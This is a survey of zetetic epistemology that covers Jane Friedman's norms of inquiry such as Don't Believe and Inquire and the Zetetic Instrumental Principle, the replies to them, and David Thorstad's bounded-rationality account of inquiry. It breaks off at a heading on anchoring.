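# Zetetic epistemology: norms of inquiry and norms of belief

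## What is inquiry, and how does it differ from belief?

Zetetic epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies the norms of inquiry. A norm is a standard for what someone ought to or may do. Norms of inquiry (or "zetetic" norms, from a Greek word for "disposed to inquire") concern which questions to pursue, how to pursue them and when to stop. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, have recently focused mostly on the norms of belief, which concern what to believe given one's evidence and when a belief amounts to knowledge. In *The Zetetic*, Arianna Falbo traces the interest in inquiry back to the ancient sceptics, who kept every question open, and describes a revival over roughly the last decade. Much of the present debate is about whether the two kinds of norm are the same. Jane Friedman, a philosopher at New York University, favours treating them as one, while David Thorstad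 holds that they assess different things. Thorstad has also criticised how effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, reason about the risks of artificial intelligence, which raises the question of how much those criticisms depend on his theory of inquiry.

Friedman (2020) tells a story about herself in *Zetetic Epistemology*. She is walking along a waterfront and wonders why everyone's boat name starts with "S.S." She is busy with her walk, so she doesn't pursue the question. A week later she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it. She searches online, learns that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship, and decides against the prefix because her boat is a canoe.

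We can ask whether she should have believed the answer when she did, how certain she should have been, and whether a guess on the waterfront would have been good enough. We can also ask whether the question was worth wondering about, whether she should have interrupted her walk to pursue it, and whether an online search was the best way to find out. Epistemologists have well-developed answers to the first set of questions. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence, the information that bears on its truth, supports it well enough. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Neither theory addresses whether she should have interrupted her walk.

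A person can take several attitudes to an answer, and three of them matter below. To believe something fully is to take it to be so. A degree of belief, or credence, is a level of confidence, which philosophers measure on a scale from 0 to 1. To suspend judgment is to take no side on the question.

### The course of an inquiry

Friedman pictures a typical inquiry as a line with three points. A person opens a question by becoming curious about it, then starts actively trying to answer it, and finally settles it. Many inquiries don't pass through all three points, because people lose interest, die, or stumble on an answer without looking for it. In Friedman's usage, someone who comes to believe a false answer has also settled the question.

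Opening a question puts it on what Friedman calls a research agenda, which is everything a person wants to know at a time, from the great mysteries to where a phone bill is. Norms already apply to what is on this agenda. Someone who wonders whether Joe or Ali went to the party should plausibly also wonder whether Joe went, or whether Ali did. It seems a mistake to wonder how many people attended Hillary Clinton's presidential inauguration, since it never took place. Friedman also argues that being curious about a question involves suspending judgment about it, so a question should not be on a person's agenda when she should not suspend judgment about it.

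Even faint curiosity is enough to put a question on a person's agenda, so agendas are crowded. Active investigation takes attention and effort, which are limited, so a person can pursue only some of these questions. Friedman lists factors that count in deciding which ones they should pursue: how curious they are, how badly they need the answer, how valuable it would be, how likely they are to get it, and how hard the work is. She offers no formula for making the choice.

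Once an inquirer has taken up a question, strategic norms govern how she tries to answer it. If you are in your living room and want to know whether the stove is off, you could walk to the kitchen, drive to the office and phone a neighbour who has a key to check and post you the answer, or try to build a device that sees through the wall. Anyone can rank these methods, but a theory that covers only belief has no norms for ranking them. Its norms mostly concern the third point in inquiry, where the inquirer asks whether her evidence is good enough to settle on an answer.

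Friedman argues that the earlier norms belong to epistemology because passive and active ways of gathering evidence are continuous. She quotes the astronomer John Herschel, who in 1831 described observation and experiment as passive and active forms of the same thing, differing in degree. If epistemologists assess what a person concludes when she happens to hear thunder, it is odd for them not to assess her knocking on a colleague's door to learn whether the colleague is in. Gathering evidence is also never purely bodily, because no one gathers evidence without learning something. This is a decent case for extending the subject, though Friedman finds that the added norms conflict with those epistemologists already accept.

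### Why action is not enough

*Inquiry and Belief* (Friedman 2017, published in *Noûs* in 2019) argues that actions such as knocking on doors, making calls or searching one's memory are not what makes an activity inquiry. A detective who drives to a suspect's house and knocks is inquiring into a bank robbery, but someone visiting a friend might do the same things. Even a long series of such actions isn't enough, because an actor preparing for a role could shadow the detective all day and copy every move without caring who robbed the bank. Bodily action isn't necessary either, unless we want to deny that Descartes was inquiring when he reasoned his way to "I think, therefore I am".

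Unlike the actor, the detective is trying to figure something out. Friedman thinks it often does no harm to call this aim a desire to know, but she doubts that the description is literally correct. Very simple creatures inquire, and they may have no desires about their own states of mind. A detective may also investigate how much money her partner stole while wishing not to find out. Friedman therefore takes the central attitude in inquiry to be directed at the question itself. Curiosity, wondering, contemplating and deliberating are all ways of asking a question in thought, and she calls them interrogative attitudes. She claims that anyone inquiring into a question has some such attitude towards it the whole time.

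Having the attitude may still not be sufficient for inquiry. In *Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, Adam Pautz (2015) describes his mind wandering in a departmental meeting. He contemplates for three seconds how much physical space the Internet takes up, then returns to the meeting. Pautz says he was not inquiring into the size of the Internet, and that inquiry would begin when he asked a friend or looked it up. He was responding to an early draft in which Friedman made the attitude both necessary and sufficient. The published paper claims only that it is necessary, so the objection no longer applies, and in *Zetetic Epistemology* Friedman grants that one can, in a sense, be curious about a question without inquiring into it.

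Daniel Friedman, in *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025), takes the same worry further and centres his account on a different state of mind, the intention to answer a question. (He is a philosopher at Stanford; "Friedman" alone will continue to mean Jane Friedman.) On his account, an inquirer has this intention and has begun to act on it. Intending to find something out commits a person to working out the steps and setting aside plans that would get in the way, while daydreaming about subatomic particles involves no such commitment. If daydreaming were inquiry, and inquirers ought to take steps towards answering their questions, people would be neglecting duties whenever they daydreamed.

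He also argues against the weaker claim that inquiry requires an interrogative attitude. In his example, a disenchanted scientist runs experiments on an assigned question with no curiosity about the result, yet she is surely inquiring. This is less damaging to Friedman's view than it looks, because Friedman allows for inquirers who are not curious and requires only that they be asking the question in some way. But then it is hard to say what "asking" adds to intending to find out. The intention account seems to me clearer than the interrogative-attitude account about the start of inquiry.

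### Don't Believe and Inquire

Friedman then asks how this attitude relates to belief. She uses three versions of a story about Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective, in which someone has shot a doctor. In the first, Morse investigates in the normal way and solves the crime. In the second, Morse shot the doctor himself, and he goes through the same motions so that nobody will suspect him. In the third, an old enemy shot the doctor and has planted false memories in Morse's mind and false evidence in his flat. Morse is convinced that he did it, so he again pretends to investigate to cover it up.

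Only the first Morse is curious about who killed the doctor. The other two are pretending, the third just as much as the second, even though the third's belief is false. So belief seems to rule out curiosity, whether or not the belief amounts to knowledge.

A person can believe the answer to a question and still wonder about it, as when she knows where her keys are but the knowledge has slipped her mind. But it is hard to imagine someone still wondering while fully aware that she believes the answer. Friedman points out that the same is true of other incoherent states. People do hold contradictory beliefs, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it is hard to picture anyone doing so while fully aware of the whole set. She concludes that believing and inquiring are incoherent together, and proposes a norm, Don't Believe and Inquire (DBI): one ought not both have an interrogative attitude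 towards a question and believe a complete answer to it at the same time.

A complete answer leaves nothing of the question open. If I ask who in the café is drinking tea, "the person at the corner table" may be true and still leave the other tables unaccounted for, so DBI allows me to believe it and keep inquiring. DBI forbids only the combination of believing a complete answer and inquiring into the question, and it does not specify which of the two to give up. It applies at one time, so a person who believed an answer yesterday may reopen the question today. It also allows someone who is sure of an answer to collect more evidence, for example to convince obstinate friends, provided she is not trying to settle the matter for herself.

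Friedman gives two more arguments for DBI. One is that certain assertions sound terrible, such as "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor." DBI explains why, since the speaker expresses a belief and then reports an attitude that clashes with it. The same problem arises when we describe other people. Suppose we are planning a surprise party for John, and I tell you that he thinks we are all going home after work but is wondering where we are going after work. You would find his state of mind puzzling.

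The other support for DBI comes from high-stakes cases. A traveller who desperately needs to arrive on time should check the timetable again, and many philosophers feel that she also should not yet believe that the train leaves at seven. Friedman explains why the stakes affect what she should believe by arguing that she ought not both inquire and believe, and that she ought to inquire, so she ought not believe. Drawing this conclusion from the two premises requires a further principle, which Friedman assumes without argument. The judgment that the traveller should not yet believe is also open to dispute. Critics of DBI think that the person in this kind of case believes, or even knows, and is right to check.

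### Belief settles a question, confidence does not

Friedman builds an account of belief on DBI. Philosophers often call belief a settled opinion without explaining what is settled. She suggests that an attitude closes a question if one cannot coherently hold that attitude while asking the question. Belief meets this condition, but hope does not, since one can hope that all four Beatles went to the party while wondering whether they did.

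You can also be highly confident of an answer and still reasonably inquire into the question. Suppose someone tosses four fair coins out of your sight, and you have a bet on the result. Only one of the sixteen possible sequences is all heads, so your credence that they did not all land heads should be 15/16, or 0.9375. It is still sensible to wonder whether they all landed heads, and to go and look. With *n* coins, that credence is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows, but wondering remains sensible. Friedman extends the argument to infinitely many tosses, where the chance of all heads is zero, and she thinks it would still be reasonable to check.

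The argument needs only one coherent case of curiosity at each level of confidence, so curiosity need not be appropriate whenever confidence is high. If the argument works, philosophers who hope to explain full belief as just a high degree of belief cannot do so, because belief closes questions and confidence of any strength need not. Closing a question is also different from holding on to an answer. Richard Holton and others have argued that beliefs are stable, in that believers resist reconsidering them. Friedman's claim concerns only what someone can coherently ask while holding a belief, even if the belief lasts only a minute.

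All of this depends on DBI, because if people can rationally inquire into what they believe, then compatibility with inquiry does not distinguish belief from high confidence.

### Double-checking

People often double-check things they already know, and they do not seem irrational. Daniel Friedman reproduces two of the examples in Falbo's *Inquiring Minds Want to Improve*. Evelyn, a surgeon, has studied her patient's file and knows that the left kidney has to come out. Before operating, she tells her resident that she knows this but will look at the chart once more to be absolutely sure. Seamus, who collects facts about wolves, knows that the Italian for "wolf" is "lupo", but he looks it up anyway while waiting in a bookshop.

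Friedman answers that DBI permits double-checking as long as the checker first gives up the belief, typically by suspending judgment, and then reopens the question. This answer is consistent and works for someone shaken by a new doubt. But it fits Evelyn's case badly, because if she had suspended judgment, she should not be telling her resident that she knows.

Pautz argues the point with the example of Johnny, a boy who believes in God because of what adults have told him. Johnny starts reading philosophers because he wants to know, or at least to be surer. He still goes to church and relies on his belief in everyday reasoning, so nothing in his life looks like suspended judgment. A defender could say that Johnny was merely confident and never really believed. Pautz answers that Johnny and everyone around him would call it belief, and that philosophers should not dictate how people use the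 word. I find this answer hard to reject. The Morse stories cannot settle the matter, because both pretending Morses are convinced, and Pautz agrees that it is odd to go on inquiring after clinching evidence. His own examples concern beliefs that their holders recognise as less than ideal.

Another defence is that double-checkers have moved on to a new question. Evelyn, for example, might be asking whether the chart offers further evidence. Elise Woodard has objected that this attributes to people questions they are not clearly asking, and the attribution looks forced in the case of Seamus and his dictionary.

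Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, accepts most of Friedman's picture, including the idea that believing something means treating it as settled, but denies that this makes inquiring into it incoherent. He thinks the best argument for incoherence is that someone who already believes an answer could finish the inquiry in one step, by reasoning "*p*, therefore *p*". But inquirers can have good reason not to use all the information they have, much as a court excludes some evidence. If the surgeon had misremembered the morning's meeting, she would still have held the same belief before looking at the chart, but not afterwards. To get this protection against error, she has to leave her memory out of the check, which she can do while still trusting it.

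Weatherson gives other reasons for inquiring into what one already knows. A person who learned on good authority that eating meat is wrong may want to understand why, and a scientist who is sure of a theory because it is elegant needs data to persuade everyone else. He does not regard any of these cases as conclusive. He also keeps a default presumption against such inquiries, which explains why a surgeon who checks the chart for the seventeenth time is doing something wrong, since she has nothing worthwhile left to gain.

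That thought suggests possible replacements for DBI. Falbo takes inquiry to aim at epistemic improvement, which may fall short of knowledge or go beyond it. Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* proposes that one should not inquire into a question if it would be rational to be sure that inquiring will bring no improvement. Bob Beddor, in an abstract that appears in PhilArchive's *Citations of Inquiry and Belief*, argues that if one can know without being absolutely certain, then inquiry does not aim at knowledge. Pautz's replacement is closer to Friedman's norm. He would forbid people to inquire into a question when they know that they already know the answer. This would permit Johnny's inquiry, but it would still forbid Evelyn's if she knows that she knows.

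Daniel Friedman tries to preserve the spirit of DBI by letting the goal of inquiry vary. An intention to answer a question specifies, at least roughly, what state will count as having answered it. Often that state is belief or knowledge, but with a patient on the operating table it is certainty. His norm forbids intending to reach a state you think you are already in, just as it would be bizarre for a sitting president to intend to become president. Evelyn has knowledge but intends to reach certainty, so she doesn't violate the norm, and the question she is inquiring into is still the one about the kidney.

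This handles the examples better than asking Evelyn to give up her belief, and it still implies that someone is wrong to inquire again with no further aim. But it is a problem for Friedman's account of belief. If the inquirer's intention determines which state closes a question, then belief closes a question only when the inquirer set out to close it by forming a belief. DBI would then hold for many ordinary inquiries, but it would not be a general truth about what belief is.

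## Do the norms of inquiry conflict with the norms of belief?

Don't Believe and Inquire is a proposed norm against inquiring into a question while believing an answer to it. A wider conflict arises between inquiring into one question and forming beliefs about everything else. *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (Friedman 2020) introduces this conflict with an example in which Friedman works in the window business and needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and concentrates for an hour on counting them.

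In that hour she could also learn many other things from what she sees and hears on the street. She could draw conclusions from what she already knows, such as what time it is in Shanghai or whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life. She does hardly any of this, because it would make her lose count. Epistemologists don't usually recommend ignoring good evidence, but she has to ignore it to succeed in her inquiry.

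### The argument

Friedman sets a norm of inquiry, the Zetetic Instrumental Principle (ZIP), against two norms of belief. ZIP is the principle that if one wants to figure out a question, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. The "a" in the names of the two norms of belief stands for "act", because they govern acts of forming beliefs, which she calls judging.

- **EPa:** someone who has excellent evidence for a proposition *p* at a time is permitted to judge *p* at that time.
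- **KPa:** someone who is in a position to come to know *p* at a time is permitted to come to know *p* at that time.

Hardly any epistemologist would want to deny either norm. It is difficult to say what could be wrong, epistemically, with coming to know something.

Friedman also assumes that "ought" and "permitted" are duals, meaning that a person ought to do something exactly when she is not permitted to refrain from it. If she cannot do two things at once, doing one means not doing the other, so when she ought to do one, she is not permitted to do the other.

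1. She wants to know, by a deadline, how many windows the building has.
2. Staying focused on the count is a necessary means to finding out.
3. So, by ZIP, she ought to stay focused on the count.
4. At some point she cannot both stay focused and form a certain belief about the street, for which she has excellent evidence.
5. So, by duality, she is not permitted to form that belief at that point.
6. By EPa she is permitted to form it, and if it would be knowledge, KPa permits it too.
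7. If all these norms are epistemic, forming the belief is both epistemically permissible and epistemically impermissible.

The deadline matters because without one the person counting could watch the street first and count later. Friedman also stipulates that no other inquiry competes with this one and that the person has good reason to want the answer. ZIP settles only what she ought to do as far as inquiry goes, so perhaps she should still leave if someone phones about an accident at the window factory.

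She can comply with all three norms by counting windows and not using her permissions, but the norms still contradict each other about what she may do. One might reply that EPa and KPa give only weak permissions, which ZIP outweighs. But then people would often not be permitted, in the end, to believe what their excellent evidence supports, and Friedman thinks this differs little from rejecting EPa.

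### Requirements and states

Many epistemologists hold that people are required, not just permitted, to believe what their evidence supports. If so, the counter ought to count and also ought to form a great many beliefs about the street, and she will violate some norm whatever she does. Some philosophers find such norms too demanding and would treat them as ideals. But a person who spends the hour people-watching comes close to the ideal of knowing all she can while failing completely at her inquiry.

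Norms for having beliefs cause less trouble than norms for forming them. Forming a belief about a passer-by may distract the counter, but having one need not, so ZIP does not directly contradict a permission to have the belief. Friedman still finds the result uncomfortable, because the counter is permitted to have beliefs that she is not permitted to form. If the norm requires her to have a belief, she ought to have one that she is not permitted to form, and obeying ZIP can mean violating that requirement.

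### Friedman's way out

Friedman thinks every response she considers has drawbacks. One could accept that epistemic norms contradict each other, but she doubts that norms that regularly do so form a genuine domain, as moral norms do. Rejecting ZIP looks hopeless to her, since inquirers are pursuing a goal. ZIP could be reworded to require inquirers either to take the necessary means or to stop wanting the answer. That removes the direct contradiction, but the contradiction returns for people who have excellent reason to find out the answer, because they can't escape the requirement by dropping the question.

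She expects many readers to prefer separating the domains, so that ZIP is not epistemic and EPa and KPa are not norms of inquiry. She instead defends the unity view, on which epistemic norms and norms of inquiry are the same norms. She argues that norms of inquiry are epistemic because they guide people towards knowledge and understanding. ZIP can be epistemic even though it is about means to an end. Some philosophers hold that people should follow their evidence because doing so is a means to knowledge, and they don't conclude that this norm is non-epistemic. She also thinks it is too narrow to assess only the moment when someone forms a belief.

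Friedman's case is weaker for the converse claim, that all epistemic norms are norms of inquiry. She mostly defends it by asking why anyone should conform to norms of belief if they don't help people inquire. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, points out that moral norms bind people whether or not they serve anyone's goals, and that norms of belief might do the same. In her other paper, *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman asks for less than full unity, since she holds that expanding epistemology to cover inquiry does not require every norm of inquiry to be epistemic.

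Friedman prefers to give up EPa and KPa. People would no longer always be permitted to believe what their evidence supports. Presumably they would be permitted to when doing so serves their inquiries in the right way, though she does not work out the details. She admits that this option has problems too. Suppose you should be working out your share of a restaurant bill, but you eavesdrop and learn that someone at the next table had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. You know this, so your belief is presumably justified. And if a belief is justified, it was presumably permissible to form it. But on the revised view it was not permissible to form this one, so anyone who accepts that view has to reject one of these two plausible principles.

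### Thorstad's focal point view

In *Inquiry and the epistemic* (2021), Thorstad agrees that Friedman has found a lasting tension but thinks her response revises too much. He objects that the unity view recasts norms of belief as norms of inquiry against the wishes of the philosophers who proposed them. Richard Feldman, a leading evidentialist, wrote, for example, that evidentialism does not address how to conduct inquiry over time.

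Thorstad's alternative starts from two cases about action. In Lake, Mudge sees a child drowning and flips a coin to decide whether to save the child. It lands heads, so she does. She ought to intend to save the child, but she ought not to decide by flipping a coin. In Beach, a lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide and immediately decides to save the nearest. She could have seen that someone else needed saving first, so she ought to have had a different intention. But a slower method would have taken more time for little gain, so she decided in the way she ought.

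Thorstad calls this kind of mismatch "level tension". Following Shelly Kagan, he uses "focal points" for the things we can assess, such as intentions, beliefs and inquiries. The amount of level tension depends on the term of assessment. He takes rationality to be responding correctly to reasons, so Mudge's intention is irrational because she formed it in response to a coin, and her method is irrational too. The lifeguard's method may be rational even though her intention is not.

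Thorstad then applies this distinction to the weak evidentialist norm, which says that believing *p* is permissible when one's total evidence clearly and decisively supports it. This could mean that a person with such evidence is permitted to believe *p*, which is a norm of belief, or that she is permitted to start some inquiry that leads her to believe *p*, which is a norm of inquiry. He thinks evidentialists mean the norm of belief, and he rejects the norm of inquiry wherever it conflicts with ZIP.

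Suppose the detective Holmes is interviewing a murder witness when he notices a bird flying strangely outside the window. If he watches the bird, he inquires irrationally, but his well-supported beliefs about it are rational. In a second case, Boss, who runs a laboratory, is rude and abusive, and her employees give her plenty of evidence that they don't love her. Believing that they don't would ruin her productivity and leave many research questions unanswered. Avoiding the evidence may be a rational strategy for inquiry, but if she believes that she is loved, her belief is irrational. Thorstad adds that the strategy looks less clearly rational once we count all her epistemic goals, since one false belief may lead to others. The opposite verdicts in each case don't contradict each other, because one is about the inquiry and the other is about the belief.

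But EPa and KPa concern acts of forming beliefs, and it isn't obvious whether the focal point view should group such acts with inquiry or with belief. If forming a belief is part of inquiry, then EPa is a norm of inquiry, and Thorstad has to reject it when it conflicts with ZIP, which is the revision Friedman recommends. If forming a belief belongs with belief, then EPa and ZIP still contradict each other about the same act. So the focal point view preserves norms for states but not EPa. The remaining dispute is partly about whether traditional epistemologists cared only about norms for states, and Feldman's remark suggests that some of them did care mainly about states.

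The view also works better for permissions than for requirements. Mudge could have reached the right intention by a better method, but the window counter has no permissible way to acquire beliefs about the street during her hour. If she ought to have those beliefs anyway, she cannot do everything she ought to do. Worse, since she cannot both have them and count, duality implies that she is not permitted to count. To avoid this, Thorstad could deny that duality applies across focal points, or hold that evidence permits belief but never requires it.

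Falbo raises a different worry, that norms of inquiry may also apply to beliefs. Enzo is a scientist who cannot work when he suspects that his colleagues dislike him. They do dislike him, and he has overwhelming evidence of it, but through wishful thinking he comes to believe that everyone in the lab finds him the friendliest person around, and his research flourishes. If ZIP can require a belief because it helps inquiry, then Enzo's belief is rational by ZIP but irrational by the norms of belief.

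Thorstad's treatment of Boss suggests that ZIP assesses Enzo's act of getting himself to believe this, and that the verdict on the act does not carry over to the belief. The example is harder for the unity view to explain. Friedman could keep a ban on believing without good evidence, but on her view the ban would have to serve inquiry, and here it hinders it.

### Repairing the norms of belief

In *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Haziza (2023) accepts that ZIP is epistemic and changes the norms for acts of forming beliefs. EPa conflates which propositions to take a stance on with which stance to take. Haziza's replacement covers only the stance. If you have excellent evidence for *p* and take an attitude to *p* at all, you are permitted to judge *p* or, in a stronger version, ought to. Neither implies that the window counter may take a stance on what is happening in the street,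 so neither contradicts ZIP.

There is a reason to make the change that does not depend on ZIP. Someone may have excellent evidence for two propositions but be able to form only one belief at a time, so a norm that requires her to believe both at once generates a contradiction. Haziza's norm requires nothing of her until she takes a stance. But the permissive version needs careful reading, because ZIP would contradict it again if turning to the street gave a counter an unconditional permission to judge.

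Like Friedman, Haziza gives up EPa, but replaces it with something different. For Friedman, whether a belief is permitted depends on whether it serves inquiry, while for Haziza, only the evidence matters once you take a stance. Haziza also has a good answer to the puzzle about the eavesdropping diner. Suppose a student breaks a rule against using phones in an exam by taking a picture of himself. Taking the picture was against the rules, but having it is not. In the same way, the diner should have been doing sums, but there is nothing wrong with his belief about the Thanksgiving guests. This answer requires denying that a justified belief must have been permissible to form, which seems a small concession.

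### Is ZIP practical?

Falbo thinks the contradiction never arises, because ZIP is a practical norm. If Charlie wants to cook a gourmet dinner, he has reason to go to the grocery store. Ordinary practical norms govern his shopping, and we wouldn't add a special domain of gastronomic norms to explain it. Similarly, wanting knowledge does not turn the norms for pursuing it into epistemic norms. If it did, there would be an epistemic norm that hungry inquirers should eat a sandwich, since people inquire better when they have eaten.

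Christoph Kelp, who defends an inquiry-centred epistemology, offers a way to distinguish inquiry from grocery shopping. People can shop without any culinary aim, but nobody can inquire without trying to find something out. Falbo answers that chess and baseball have built-in aims too, and that it would be excessive to give each game its own domain of norms. The grocery analogy shows that having an epistemic goal is not enough to make a norm epistemic, but it leaves open what is enough. Philosophers who think that following the evidence is itself a means to knowledge will also want to know why the norms of belief don't become practical as well.

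Domínguez's *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn* treats Friedman's argument as a dilemma. Either we accept the unity view and replace norms such as EPa, or we keep those norms and explain why the case for unity fails. Domínguez keeps them, and supports this choice with two examples. Erika, on an idle walk, looks up a film's showing time on a reliable website. Eric, an estate agent, does the same when he should be checking a property for problems before two clients arrive in five minutes. If ZIP is epistemic, Eric's judgment is epistemically impermissible and Erika's is not, although they have the same evidence.

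Friedman could say that they differ epistemically because they have different questions to answer. Domínguez replies that practical needs largely determine which questions come first, so epistemic permission would depend on those needs. This reply probably won't persuade Friedman, who already accepts the same verdict about the diner. But it shows how often epistemic verdicts would vary with matters that have no bearing on whether a belief is true.

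Friedman points out that if ZIP is a practical norm, then practical norms regularly forbid people from forming beliefs that epistemic norms permit. Falbo regards this as a familiar kind of conflict. For example, a mother may have strong evidence that her son committed a serious crime but a strong practical reason not to believe it.

### Thorstad's later position

In 2021 Thorstad still counted some norms of inquiry as epistemic. He adopted the test that a norm is epistemic if it derives from the value of goods such as true belief, knowledge or understanding. A duty to gather evidence to gain true beliefs passes this test. ZIP passes only in part, because its force also comes from what a person wants to figure out.

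A year later he had changed his mind. Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, argues that we lack adequate reason to think that inquiries are epistemically rational or justified, or that people epistemically ought to undertake them. Chapter 4 of his book *Inquiry under bounds* (2024) defends the same position, allowing only trivial epistemic norms of inquiry. He does not deny that ZIP is true or important, that epistemologists should study inquiry, or that there are epistemic reasons to inquire. But he thinks these reasons contribute to a single overall verdict, which his theory of inquiry, reason-responsive consequentialism, is meant to supply.

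Thorstad takes the standard arguments for epistemic norms of belief and asks whether they carry over to inquiry. Thomas Kelly argues that people cannot believe things for non-epistemic reasons. A desire to go to heaven can lead someone to look for evidence that God exists, but she cannot base her belief on that desire. People can inquire for many kinds of reasons, though, such as checking the weather because they are planning a picnic. Nishi Shah argues that when we ask whether to believe *p*, we end up asking whether *p* is true. Thorstad responds that asking whether to inquire into *p* is different, since the answer depends on how much the question matters, how hard it is and what else one could be investigating.

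He also appeals to how people talk about inquiry. When they criticise an inquiry, they often cite practical considerations, for example that looking into some conspiracy theory is a waste of time. And he thinks we can explain how people inquire, and how inquiry contributes to their beliefs, without positing epistemic norms of inquiry.

These arguments mostly shift the burden of proof. Having practical reasons to inquire doesn't rule out epistemic norms of inquiry, just as having selfish reasons to act doesn't rule out moral norms. The arguments therefore depend heavily on the claim that such epistemic norms would explain nothing. But the new position fills the gap in the focal point view. If ZIP is not epistemic, a single act of judging can be epistemically permissible even though the window counter ought not to do it overall, so step 7 of Friedman's argument no longer follows.

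In a response published with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Alexandra Peláez objects to the book on the grounds that an inquiry can be good or bad as an inquiry. Someone who investigates a conspiracy theory can do it well or badly, depending on whether she uses reliable sources and weighs the counterevidence, even if it was a mistake to investigate it at all. Likewise, if someone choosing a cereal starts comparing scissors, the inquiry has gone wrong because scissors are irrelevant, not merely because time is short.

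In his reply in Syndicate, Thorstad says he can accept much of this. Calling something good as an inquiry makes a claim about value, and it does not follow that anyone ought to inquire in that way. The standards built into an activity are also not automatically epistemic. For example, choosing a cereal is practical inquiry, which ends in an intention rather than a belief, and few philosophers think epistemic norms govern it. If relevance matters there too, it is not a specifically epistemic standard.

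That works better for the cereal example than for the conspiracy theory, where the inquirer is trying to find out what is true. Suppose two people each waste a week investigating the theory, one weighing the counterevidence and the other ignoring it. Thorstad can say that the careful one inquired better. Peláez must also claim that the careless one broke a requirement that the careful one met, even though neither should have been investigating the theory at all.

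## How should an agent with limited time and ability inquire?

Thorstad holds that inquiry has no epistemic norms of its own, so he needs another account of what makes an inquiry rational. He builds one on the work of Herbert Simon, who in the 1940s began to study managers whose decisions did not match economists' predictions. The economists' models left out the effort of deciding. Simon thought he could describe good management more accurately by studying the shortcuts managers use when they have too little time and information to work everything out.

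In the 1970s Simon distinguished theories of substantive rationality, which assess what people end up believing, preferring or choosing, from theories of procedural rationality, which assess how they work it out, given what human minds can do. In *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Thorstad treats the recent interest in inquiry as part of the shift from substantive to procedural theories. He argues that the problems epistemologists now discuss mostly arise for bounded agents, who have limited abilities and for whom thinking and gathering evidence take time and effort. Someone who could never make a mistake would not need to double-check, and someone with unlimited attention could count the windows of the Chrysler Building while watching the street.

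Theories of belief can easily leave out these limits. Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2, is easy to believe, but for centuries nobody could prove it. If people ought to believe everything that follows logically from what they know, mathematicians ought to have believed the theorem even before it was proved, but no sensible theory of inquiry would have required them to find the proof.

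### The Standard Picture

In *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad argues against what the philosopher Edward Stein called the Standard Picture, the view that rationality consists entirely in consistency or coherence. It requires beliefs to be logically consistent, credences to obey the laws of probability, and preferences to satisfy certain axioms. Psychologists have found that people often break these rules. For example, people judge it more probable that two things are both true than that one of them is, and they decide differently when the same problem is worded differently.

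In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)*, one of five Brains Blog posts summarising the book, Thorstad says we can respond to these findings by concluding either that people are irrational or that the theory leaves something out. He points out that under the Standard Picture, the same requirements apply to toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads, although their minds differ enormously. Nobody thinks a person ought to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and he thinks limits on thinking matter in the same way as limits on strength.

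Thorstad argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2024) that people are often rational to use heuristics, simple methods that typically ignore some of the available evidence. He gives three reasons. A heuristic may be nearly as accurate as a harder method and take much less time and effort. Sometimes people cannot carry out the harder method at all. And sometimes the heuristic is more accurate, because a complex method can fit accidents in past data too closely. Every well-known heuristic does badly in some environments, so critics need to show that a heuristic often fails where people normally use it, not just in a laboratory.

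### Reason-responsive consequentialism

In Part 3 of the Brains Blog series, Thorstad explains which inquiries are rational using a theory he calls reason-responsive consequentialism. Its first component is that an inquiry is right exactly when it promotes the most value of any available option. The alternatives include other ways of answering the question, other questions, and doing something else entirely.

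The best way to inquire depends on the inquirer's total evidence. Suppose a traveller looks up her train in an official timetable that contains a misprint. Phoning the station would have turned out better, but she was right to use the timetable because her evidence did not favour the extra trouble of phoning. Her opinion about how to inquire does not settle the matter either. If she had a notice in her bag announcing a new timetable, trusting the old one could be wrong even if she expected it to work.

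As with Mudge and her coin, an inquirer is rational only if she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She doesn't have to think about those reasons consciously, since Thorstad allows that people can respond to reasons without being aware of their own strategies.

The last component is a broad list of what may be valuable for its own sake, including health, wealth, knowledge and understanding. Knowledge can therefore count in favor of an inquiry even when it isn't useful, but it has to be weighed against the time and money it takes to acquire. Thorstad uses this theory to assess the inquiry, and assesses the resulting belief separately.

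Asking bounded agents to find the best inquiry seems to start a regress, because finding it takes another inquiry, and each decision about how to decide raises another. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) addresses this problem. On his theory, deliberating about how to inquire is itself an activity that may or may not be worth the time and effort. The traveller can be right to consult the timetable without first proving that she should. But it follows that people will often fail to pick the best inquiry, which matters for an objection below.

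### Arguments for the theory

Part 4 of the Brains Blog series gives three arguments. The first is that a theory of inquiry for bounded agents should at least explain how to trade one use of time against another, why important questions deserve more thought, and why stereotyping is often irrational even though stereotypes look much like useful heuristics. Thorstad would defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary.

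Consequentialism handles trade-offs and stakes well, because both involve weighing good and bad consequences. Thorstad argues that theories on which inquiry aims at knowledge do worse, because agents should often use a quick method that falls short of knowledge. His treatment of stereotyping is less secure. He explains what is wrong with stereotyping by the size of the harm it risks, so his view might permit a stereotyped guess that would never affect anyone. Some people will think that such a guess is still a bad way to think about a person.

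His second argument is that the theory accounts for norms that are hard to explain on other theories. One is that people should work out some, but not all, of the logical consequences of their beliefs. In chess the rules determine the best move, but nobody can calculate far enough to find it. How far a player ought to calculate depends on her abilities and on what she would gain by calculating further. Another norm is that people owe their friends some partiality in how they think about them. Thorstad treats this as a duty about inquiry, so someone might owe an accused friend a longer search for innocent explanations without having to believe she is innocent.

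The third argument is that the theory can show that some apparent irrationality results from rational inquiry. This argument rests on two much-studied psychological findings.

### Anchoring

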